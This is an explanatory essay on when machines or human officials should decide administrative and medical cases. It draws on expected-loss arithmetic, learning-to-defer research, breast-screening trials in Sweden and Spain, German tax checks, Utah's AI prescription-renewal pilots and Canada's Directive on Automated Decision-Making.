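The *expected loss* from a decision is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the cost of the mistake. A human decision also costs working time. The machine should therefore decide a case when its expected loss is less than the human's expected loss plus the cost of the human's time:

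mL < hL + c

Here m and h are the machine's and the human's chances of getting this case wrong, L is the cost of a mistake, and c is the cost of the human's time. Dividing by L gives a simpler test, m − h < c/L.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications. A mistake costs €200 (L), an officer's time costs €10 per application (c), and running the machine costs almost nothing. Since c/L is 10/200, or 5%, the machine should decide an application unless it is at least five percentage points more likely than an officer to make a mistake.

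| Applications | Number | Machine wrong | Officer wrong | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 700 | 1% | 2% | Machine |
| Moderate | 200 | 8% | 5% | Machine |
| Difficult | 100 | 30% | 15% | Officer |

The next table compares this split with the alternatives.

| Arrangement | Mistakes | Cost of mistakes | Cost of officers' time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides everything | 53 | €10,600 | €0 | €10,600 |
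| Officers decide everything | 39 | €7,800 | €10,000 | €17,800 |
| Officers decide difficult applications | 38 | €7,600 | €1,000 | €8,600 |
| Officers decide moderate and difficult ones | 32 | €6,400 | €3,000 | €9,400 |

The cheapest split results in one fewer mistake than if officers decided every application, at less than half the cost. Having officers decide the moderate applications too would prevent six more mistakes, saving €1,200, but would take €2,000 of their time. If a mistake cost €500, the threshold would fall to two percentage points, and officers should decide the moderate applications as well.

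### Estimating who will do better

An office doesn't know m and h for each application, so it has to estimate them. The simplest method is to set a confidence threshold and let the machine decide an application only when its confidence score is high enough.

Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads* describes a breast screening system of this kind, built by the German company Vara, that refers a mammogram to a radiologist when it can't confidently rule out cancer. In a test on old mammograms, the AI alone found 84.6% of cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of healthy women, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*. The average radiologist did better on both measures, with 87.2% and 93.4%. Splitting the mammograms between them raised the figures to 89.8% and 94.4%. A machine that is worse than people overall can still improve the results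 if it decides only the cases it is sure about. Some of the gain may have come from the help the AI gave radiologists with the mammograms it referred.

A confidence threshold does not account for how accurately people decide the cases they receive. If officers also got 30% of the difficult applications wrong, sending them those 100 would cost €1,000 without reducing the number of mistakes.

In 2019, Maithra Raghu and colleagues estimated human and machine error case by case. They used retinal photographs that several doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease, so they could learn which kinds of image doctors tend to get wrong. A hospital could then send doctors the images on which they have the largest advantage over the machine, even if the machine's confidence score is higher for some of those images than for some it grades itself.

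*Learning to defer* goes further by taking the human's strengths into account when training the machine. Suppose officers judge the accounts of self-employed applicants well but make mistakes with long lists of payslips. A machine that works alone has to be trained to do well on both. One trained to defer can do badly on the self-employed, whose cases it will pass to officers anyway, and become better at payslips. David Madras and colleagues proposed this approach in 2018, partly to make decisions fairer. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag added "defer" to the machine's possible answers, alongside "approve" and "refuse", and proved that their training method approaches the best possible split as the data grow.

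These methods need records of what officers decided and what the right answers were. If the best judges of self-employed applicants leave, the machine will keep sending those cases to officers who are less able to judge them. Amin and colleagues point out that the methods also treat human decisions as fixed. But an officer who knows that the machine keeps the easy cases may start to expect a problem in every file.

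### Offering advice only sometimes

Even if the law requires a human to make every decision, a system can still offer advice on only some of them. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested this with 1,096 people recruited online. Each person estimated the risk that each of 50 defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. An algorithm estimated the same risk, and a second program showed its estimate only when it predicted that the algorithm's estimate was better than the person's. The second program had learned from 6,250 estimates made by other people.

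The score in this table is one minus the squared error, averaged over all estimates, so 1 is perfect.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | How often they accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | |
| At random times | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| When the program expected it to help (37% of cases) | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Exactly when it was better than their own | 0.825 | 72.3% |

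Selective advice beat constant advice, although people still did slightly worse than the algorithm alone, which scored about 0.80. People accepted advice far more often when it was occasional, even if it came at random, so its rarity may explain most of the increase. Random advice still led to worse estimates than constant advice, so timing mattered too. The method in the last row used the true outcomes, which no real system has, but it shows that people with well-timed advice could beat the algorithm.

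The participants weren't judges. Compared with constant advice, selective advice reduced false alarms from 38% to 23% but increased the share of actual violators whom people missed from 42% to 51%. A court that worries most about missed violators might prefer constant advice.

### Designing the split from an experiment

Before dividing the cases, an agency can also measure how people respond to the machine. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) did this for fact-checking.

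In one experiment, 1,501 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were true, so anyone who followed an estimate of 90% would be right 90% of the time. When the AI was confident, people did worse than they would have by following it, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. They also spent less time on those statements. But when the AI's estimate was 50%, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time.

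Based on these results, the researchers concluded that the machine should decide whenever following it would give the right answer more often than people who see its estimate do. This was true for estimates below 33% or above 69%, so people should decide the rest. The researchers then tested this split on 2,000 new people. The last column averages human time over all statements, including those the machine decided.

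| Arrangement | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who always see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| Split, people don't see the estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Split, people see the estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Splitting the cases between people and the AI worked better than using either alone. Pooled experiments suggest that such a gain is rare when people make every final decision. Once the AI had decided the cases where its confidence was high, showing people its estimates for the rest improved results by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. An agency may therefore lose little by withholding the AI's advice on the cases left to people, and doing so would avoid the risk that officers count the same evidence twice.

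The researchers chose the split to maximise accuracy, without counting the human time it took. Over 1,000 statements, the split without advice got 14 more right than the AI alone and took about four and a half hours of human work, or 19 minutes for each additional correct answer. That would be worthwhile for some decisions and far too long for others.

Better AI reduces the benefit of splitting the caseload. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, but Agarwal and colleagues also calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, given web access. The best split would send people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5%, and its advantage over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people decided every statement with the newer model's advice, they would get 83.0% right, compared with 86.4% under full automation. These figures assume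 that people would respond to GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

### Breast screening in Sweden and Spain

The best field evidence on dividing a caseload comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in southwest Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial assigned 105,934 women either to this standard procedure or to AI-supported screening (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

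The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to reveal only after their own reading. They were also supposed to recall women in the riskiest 1% for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

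The AI therefore automated the choice between one reader and two, and never cleared a woman by itself. When the software failed to process a mammogram, which happened 342 times, the woman got the standard two readers.

| Result | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
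| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The last three rows come from the trial's final results, published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) and summarised in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found more cancers and raised no more false alarms. The drop from 93 to 82 in cancers that appeared between screenings could easily be chance. But the trial narrowly met its own standard of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, as the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more.

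Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have done any harm. The trial combined dividing the mammograms with marking suspicious areas, so it also can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

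*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports on a Spanish trial of 31,301 women that went further and let AI clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. Two radiologists read the remaining mammograms with AI support. Every woman's mammogram also went through standard double reading in parallel, so nobody depended on the AI alone. Compared with standard reading, the AI-supported procedure reduced radiologists' work by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. But it also recalled 14.8% more women, which failed the trial's test for recalls. AI doesn't always increase recalls. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that they fell by about a fifth in Denmark's national programme after it introduced AI.

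Many Swedish regions have started using AI for screening, according to Lund University. If they follow the MASAI procedure, they have some protection against the AI's mistakes, because a radiologist still sees every mammogram. A region that copied the Spanish procedure without the parallel readings would save more work but would learn about a wrongly cleared woman only when her cancer appeared.

### German tax returns

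German tax offices go further than the Swedish trial. If a return raises no flag, the machine can settle it without any human involvement, except in the random checks and taxpayers' requests that Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe.

The random checks help an office decide which returns are worth flagging. Suppose officials check 1,000 unflagged returns and find mistakes averaging €400 in 20 of them. Each check recovers €8 on average, so if a check costs €30, it makes sense to let the machine settle these returns alone. If officials find mistakes averaging €800 in a quarter of the flagged returns, each of those checks recovers €200 on average. Without the random sample, the office would check only the flagged returns and couldn't tell how much it was missing in the others.

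This calculation should include mistakes that harm the taxpayer. A system designed to find only lost revenue won't flag a forgotten deduction. The taxpayer's right to ask for a human doesn't help much, because people who forget a deduction don't know they need help.

### When confidence misleads

All these ways of dividing cases depend on estimates from past cases, and the estimates are least reliable for unusual ones. Suppose a machine assigns a 95% chance of being right to each of its decisions on 1,000 applications, and 950 are right. The estimate matches its overall accuracy, but if 100 of the applications are unusual, it may be right about 97% of the ordinary ones and only 77% of the unusual ones. The unusual applications would then account for 23 of its 50 mistakes, despite having the same 95% estimate as the rest.

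With language models, the estimate also depends on how an agency obtains it. Agarwal and colleagues got 73.3% accuracy from GPT-4o by reading the probabilities it assigned to the words "true" and "false", but only 67.5% by prompting it to write out a probability. Internal probabilities aren't readily available from newer reasoning models, and the probabilities these models write out often seem to be rounded.

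An agency can reduce this risk by sending certain kinds of application to officers regardless of the machine's confidence. These might include applications that involve foreign income or a type of document the machine has never processed. The agency can also keep adjusting the estimates as new outcomes arrive, though that works better for gradual changes than for sudden ones. After a sudden change, such as a new law, officers may have to decide every application until the agency has tested the machine again.

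### Harder cases and less practice

When the machine handles the easy cases, the cases left for officers take longer on average. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applications take an officer five minutes each and the other 200 take 30 minutes. Automating the 800 removes 80% of the cases but only 40% of the work, because the officers still need 6,000 of the original 10,000 minutes. If the agency cut its staff by 80%, the remaining officers would have only 2,000 minutes, a third of what they need.

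The officers will also appear to get worse. In the earlier example, they were wrong about 3.9% of all applications but 15% of the difficult ones. A manager who saw their error rate rise after the split might conclude that the machine should handle all the applications, even though the officers were making half as many mistakes on the difficult ones as the machine would.

Cases that are hard for a machine aren't always hard for people. In the fact-checking experiment, statements the AI rated with low confidence were only slightly harder for people than the others. An agency should therefore measure how long officers take on deferred cases, and how often they get them wrong, before setting the officers' targets.

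A more serious worry is that officers will lose skills they no longer practise. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this problem in settings such as industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must also step in when something goes wrong. Stepping in takes more skill than routine work, but the operator has had less routine work in which to develop and keep that skill.

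There is some evidence from medicine that doctors can lose skill when they work with AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. Before the AI arrived, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found them in 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. The doctors using the AI still examined every patient themselves while it pointed out growths, so decision support, and not only automation, may erode skill.

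Bainbridge suggested having operators take manual control briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator. An office could give its officers a random 5% of the applications the machine would normally decide. In the earlier example, that is 45 of the 900 applications, which would cost €450 in officers' time, about 5% of the total cost of the split. New officers would also have some simple cases to learn from. If officers decided these applications before seeing the machine's answers, the office could use disagreements to find cases where the machine was wrong with high confidence. This would prepare officers less well for rare emergencies, which a small random sample is unlikely to include.

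### People whose cases are flagged

Dividing cases also means treating people differently. A flagged taxpayer may have to find receipts and wait longer for a refund, while another who made the same mistake gets one immediately. In the Swedish trial, by contrast, women with high scores got a second reader, so any unfairness would have harmed women whose scores were too low.

Uneven flagging can also make one group look less honest than another. Suppose two groups of 10,000 taxpayers each file 500 incorrect returns. The system flags 30% of returns in the first group and 10% in the second, and within each group it does no better than chance. If officials check only the flagged returns and catch every incorrect one, they will find 150 in the first group and 50 in the second. In the records, the first group will appear to make three times as many mistakes, and a system trained on those records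 will keep flagging it more often.

Even without any prejudice in its design, a machine that has seen few cases from a small immigrant community may be less sure about its members and defer more of their cases to a human, so they wait longer. Germany keeps its criteria for flagging tax returns secret, which makes such patterns harder for taxpayers to detect, but publishing the criteria would help people evade them. For example, if people knew that officials checked travel expenses only above €2,000, many would claim €1,990.

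Having officials read every return would remove the difference in treatment, but everyone would wait longer, and officials can be prejudiced too. A tax office can instead use its random checks to compare how often each group actually makes mistakes with how often it flags that group's returns. An outside auditor could make the same comparison without publishing the criteria for flagging. The office could also set a deadline for reviewing flagged returns, so that a person who has done nothing wrong doesn't wait months for a refund.

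## Stakes, the cost of checking and public acceptance

Young, Bullock and Lecy's rule sorts tasks by their discretion, structure, data and outcomes. It doesn't consider how much harm a mistake would do, how easily someone could check the machine's answer, or whether the people affected would accept it. The harm can vary widely. A needless review only delays a refund, but the wrong drug can cause a stroke that nobody can undo.

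### Discretion and stakes

The *stakes* of a decision are the harm that follows if it is wrong. This table gives a real task for each combination of discretion and stakes. Coglianese and Lai discuss every task except the prescription renewals.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Low discretion | Sorting letters at the US Postal Service | Renewing routine prescriptions in Utah |
| High discretion | Settling disputes between eBay's buyers and sellers | Sentencing a defendant in Wisconsin |

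The rule is sensible for both letters and sentencing. A machine can sort letters on its own, and a few more misdirected letters may be acceptable if the saving is large. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let a judge consult a risk score at sentencing because the score was not the "determinative factor".

The rule fits the other two tasks less well. Deciding whether a buyer or a seller is right can take judgement, so the rule favours decision support, yet eBay uses fully automated software. A wrong decision usually costs someone the price of the item. Coglianese and Lai report that customers who have had a dispute are more likely to return to eBay than those who have never had one. Frequent shoppers have more disputes, which may explain part of this, but the software evidently doesn't drive people away.

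The cost of a mistake also depends on whether anyone corrects it in time. Robodebt's debts, for example, were legally reversible for years before the government reversed them. Suppose a wrongly refused permit costs the applicant €1,000 if the refusal stands and €50 if an appeal overturns it. If appeals overturn 90% of wrong refusals, the average mistake costs 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = €145. If they overturn only 10%, it costs €905. If an officer's time costs €10 a case, the machine should decide when its error rate is less than 6.9 percentage points above the officer's in the first situation, or less than 1.1 points above in the second. An agency therefore needs to know how many people appeal.

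High stakes alone don't favour a human. If a mistake costs €100,000, and the machine is wrong in 2% of cases and the officer in 4%, leaving the decision to the officer costs an extra €2,000 per case. But high stakes make it more important to know the error rates, which is a reason to test the machine thoroughly before automating. If the estimated difference could be off by five points, the machine might be three points worse than the officer, and using it would then cost an extra €3,000 per case.

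### Utah's prescription renewals

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI system from Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to do this, but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

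In the first phase of Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second phase, the company will check 10% of the AI's decisions, and in the third, a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months.

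Utah describes the renewals as routine and guideline-based. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) disagrees, arguing that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. The board learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, also argues that renewals often need individual judgement.

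The state's own analysis partly supports them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that a pharmacy's dispensing record may not show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug, and that such gaps matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers. A patient may therefore qualify for a renewal only because the record is incomplete.

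The officials still recommended encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their medical records or speak to a clinician. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot might help. Ordinary renewals also get less scrutiny than the Medical Licensing Board's account suggests. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve renewals in batches, and Utah's pharmacists may already give emergency refills from the dispensing record alone. But the officials conceded that a pharmacist talks to the patient in person and may remember them, which partly makes up for missing records.

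Utah made the task more suitable for automation by narrowing it. The system can't renew prescriptions for controlled substances, injectables or drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. In May, officials proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and screening patients who take certain blood thinners. A request would go to a physician if the patient reported, for example, unusual bruising or a planned operation.

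TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the first five months' results as percentages, which work out roughly as follows per 100 requests.

| The AI's recommendation | The physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Refer to a physician | Agreed | 19 |
| Refer to a physician | Found the referral overly cautious | 9 |

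A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned and usually agreed with the AI. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals, which means neither approved about two of the 72. This figure is biased in the system's favor because second physicians reviewed only the disputed renewals. If they had also reviewed the other 66 and questioned them at the same 9% rate, they would have questioned about six more.

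The results show that the AI and Doctronic's own physicians mostly reach the same conclusion from the same information, but this agreement doesn't establish that the renewals were safe, because a physician who sees only what the AI collected can't notice a missing blood test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, but physicians had authorised every renewal.

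The first phase is also too small to reliably detect rare harm. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), physicians were to review the first 250 patients. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no such harm in 250 renewals. The state has started an independent evaluation, which should make the agreement figures more trustworthy but can't make up for the small sample.

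Refusing a renewal can do harm too, since a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets may have a stroke. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. State officials had already written in their May data sheet that less caution could eventually improve access to care, but they weren't "rushing to see that happen". How cautious the system should be depends on how the harm from a bad renewal compares with the harm from a wrong refusal, and the agreement rates don't measure either.

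### Rules that depend on impact

Canada's federal government considers the stakes of a decision when determining whether a person or a system may make it. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses a system to make or support an administrative decision. The score puts the system in one of four levels.

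| Level | Likely effects of the decision | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | The system may |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The system may |
| III | High, hard to reverse and continuing | A human must |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and permanent | A human must |

Higher levels also bring stricter requirements for things like outside review and staff training. Whether the system replaces human judgement is only one of many questions in the questionnaire. A department could therefore automate a low-impact decision that takes a lot of judgement, but not a high-impact one that takes very little. Utah's pilot would probably fail this test after its first phase, because a wrong renewal can do permanent harm.

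Canada's approach makes a department think about the people affected before it buys anything. Its weakness is that it requires a human at the upper levels even if the machine makes fewer mistakes, and mistakes at those levels do the most harm. The human review may also become a formality.

A department can lower a system's impact score by adding safeguards. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, the assessment takes 15% off the impact score. A system that scored 58% would drop below 50%, from level III to level II, and could make decisions without a human. The reduction rewards careful design, but a mistake the safeguards miss does as much harm as before.

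Coglianese and Lai don't include stakes in their preconditions for automating a task, but consider them later, when an agency has to justify the system to courts, legislators and the public. They set four preconditions: enough money and expertise, a goal precise enough to express mathematically, plenty of relevant data, and *external validity*, meaning that the data match the people the system will be used to judge. The second and third closely resemble the rule's conditions on outcomes and data.

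For high-stakes decisions, they advise careful testing and often public consultation, but don't rule out automation. They think errors in an automated service that answers common questions might do little wider harm, but warn that errors in a system that decides who gets a commercial pilot's licence could have profound consequences. This approach is more consistent with expected loss than Canada's fixed limit is, but it also makes it easier for an agency to convince itself that it has tested enough.

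### What checking costs

An agency can accept a less reliable machine if it can easily catch the machine's mistakes. The AI researcher Jason Wei argued in a 2025 essay that the easier it is to verify a task's answers, the easier it is to train AI to do the task, which he called "verifier's law". A sudoku, for example, takes much less time to check than to solve. During training, a system can make millions of attempts while a program rewards the correct ones. That works best when people agree on what counts as correct and the check is fast, consistent and easy to repeat. Nobody can check millions of foster care decisions this way, because the results take years to emerge and people disagree about what a good result is.

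The same property makes a task safer to hand over, because someone can test the answer before it takes effect. Verification can then replace most human decisions. If *d* is the time an officer needs to decide a case, *v* the time needed to check the machine's answer, and *f* the share of answers that fail the check and go back to the officer, checking saves time when

v + fd < d, or v < (1 − f)d

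If an officer takes 20 minutes to decide a case and 10% of the AI's answers are wrong, checking those answers saves time as long as each check takes less than 18 minutes. With two-minute checks, 100 cases take 400 minutes, 200 for checking and 200 for redoing the ten wrong answers, compared with 2,000 minutes if the officer decides them all. This assumes that the checks find every mistake. If they find only half, the officer saves even more time, but the agency sends out five wrong decisions.

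Two answers to the same question can differ greatly in how hard they are to check. If a language model flags a mention of an earlier injury on page 212 of a 400-page file, a caseworker can confirm it in seconds. If the model finds no mention, the caseworker has to read all 400 pages to confirm that. An agency could therefore let the model find evidence for staff but be much more careful about treating a lack of findings as a reason to close a case.

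How easy a decision is to check is only loosely related to how much discretion it involves. An inspectorate can arrange its visits in countless ways, perhaps with no written guidance on how to choose between them, but a short program can check that no inspector has to be in two towns at once and that every overdue site gets a visit. The formula for a benefit may leave no discretion, yet the income that goes into it may take days to confirm. The rule based on discretion would favour decision support for the inspectorate's timetable and automation for the benefit. Ease of checking favours the opposite, at least until the agency has a reliable record of people's incomes.

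New information is sometimes a better check than a second opinion. Utah officials proposed that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test on file within 30 days of their first refill. The test can reveal a dangerous salt imbalance that neither the AI nor a physician could detect from the pharmacy record.

In 2026 the economist Christian Catalini and co-authors argued that the cost of automating tasks is falling much faster than the cost of verifying the results, because verification depends on scarce human time and experience. If they are right, agencies will be able to produce far more decisions than their staff can check, and will be tempted to release the rest unchecked. Software can do some of the checking, but mainly where there is a clear test, as there is for a timetable. On freelance projects, an AI judge passed nearly three times as many pieces of work as human evaluators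 did.

*When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving AI agents more freedom when a qualified person can spot a bad result, someone can correct it before serious harm occurs, and the possible harm is limited. It recommends that people keep decisions about what goals to set, how to interpret ambiguous evidence and how to use the results. The framework came out of a workshop, and nobody has tested whether organisations that follow it make better decisions.

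In Singapore, 70.7% of firms that had adopted AI reported higher productivity, but Wu and colleagues point out that the statistics don't fully include the time staff spend checking and repairing the output. If automation removes the simple cases that junior staff learn from, checking may also become more expensive once experienced staff retire.

### Checking before or after the decision

An agency can also check decisions after they take effect, but this is safe for the individual only if someone can still prevent the harm. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a newer pilot by Nolla Health in which an AI prescribes acne creams to adults who have not had them before. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription in advance. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that,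 a physician reviews a sample each week.

Choosing a first treatment arguably takes more judgement than renewing an old one, although the AI can choose only from approved options. The stakes are much lower because the pilot excludes oral drugs and severe acne. The wrong heart drug might kill someone within a day, but a day's use of the wrong cream will seldom do lasting damage, so a daily review can correct most mistakes in time.

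Reviewing a sample protects future patients more than present ones. If Doctronic's system renewed 1,000 prescriptions on its own and 2% were wrong, a review of 10% would find about two of the 20 mistakes. That could reveal a fault in the system, but the other 18 or so patients would keep taking the wrong drug. Utah would do better to keep checking every renewal of riskier drugs in advance and review samples of the rest.

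### Whether people accept a machine's decision

People's acceptance of automated decisions appears to depend on the task. In a 2018 experiment, Min Kyung Lee asked people to judge four kinds of decision made by a manager or an algorithm. Participants rated the algorithm as fair and trustworthy as the manager for assigning and scheduling work, which people regard as mechanical, but less so for hiring and evaluating workers. In Rosanna Nagtegaal's 2021 experiments, Dutch public employees similarly thought a human decision fairer for complex personnel matters but not for simple ones.

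These results fit the rule, but they don't show that discretion is what people care about, because hiring takes more judgement than scheduling a shift and also matters more to the person affected.

Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues had the same difficulty in *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, a study of public services in Germany. They asked 43 people to use a simulated self-service kiosk on behalf of a fictional man. In one task, participants renewed his expired identity card, and he faced a small fine. In the other, they requested larger social housing so that his son could have a room when visiting, which required an official's discretion. Either the AI decided alone, an official confirmed its decision, or an official decided with its advice.

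Neither the task nor the arrangement had a significant effect on how fair people rated the process, or on whether they would use the kiosk. The study had only about 14 people per arrangement, so it could have missed small or medium effects. Many participants also assumed the AI was in control even when an official made the decision. In interviews, however, participants readily accepted the AI for the identity card but wanted a human for the housing request, mostly for empathy and a chance to explain. Some thought the official's involvement was only symbolic, and suggested a video call or at least a name and picture.

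A British experiment asked people to compare hypothetical AI systems for processing visas and parking permits. More human involvement generally made a system more acceptable, but cost and accuracy mattered more, according to the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*. When the scenario gave officials a lot of discretion over parking permits, people preferred less human input, possibly because they feared that an official would favour some applicants over others. This preference fits poorly with the rule that people should make the decisions that involve discretion.

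Respondents in other British surveys generally preferred AI in a supporting role. Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen (2024) found that people were more accepting of AI in public decisions that were less ideologically charged, a factor distinct from both discretion and stakes.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about what they would hand over to an AI agent in their own lives. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each area of life, such as travel, money or health. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health or work. They wanted less automation where they trusted the agent less or feared that life would become less fulfilling.

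People willing to delegate at least part of a task also described how the AI should do it. They asked for help or advice in about 66% of the answers and asked the AI to carry out the task in 48%. Many asked for both. They explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override in only 9%. That figure probably understates the wish for control, since they weren't asked about it directly.

People's reasons for delegating or keeping their own tasks may not apply to an agency's decisions. Someone may insist on planning their own holiday because they enjoy it, but enjoyment is not a reason for a benefits office to have staff calculate entitlements.

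### What a stated preference can justify

An agency can use such studies to learn where automation is likely to meet resistance and what people would miss if a machine made the decision. The German interviews support giving housing applicants someone to talk to and a way to appeal to a human. An agency could provide both and still let a machine make the first decision. Acceptance also matters in practice because people who distrust a system may not apply for help they need.

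People's preferences are poor evidence of whether humans or algorithms make better decisions. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperformed humans. They also cite an audit of 844 work tasks. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. The workers may have had good reasons, such as pride in their work or fear for their jobs, but those reasons don't make the decisions more accurate.

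An agency that aims only to satisfy people's preference for human involvement may put an official's name and picture on decisions the official never assessed. The people surveyed may also differ from those affected. Most voters will never apply for social housing, and they might accept a cheap system whose mistakes harm someone else. Majority approval also does not make it lawful to take money from people who owe nothing.

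An agency can learn more about whether people accept automated decisions by giving applicants a real choice than by asking them about a fictional applicant. It could offer a machine's decision today or an officer's in three weeks, and tell applicants how often each is wrong. This suits a parking permit, where a mistake mostly harms the applicant, but it would not suit a report of child abuse, because the parent would be choosing how much risk the child takes.
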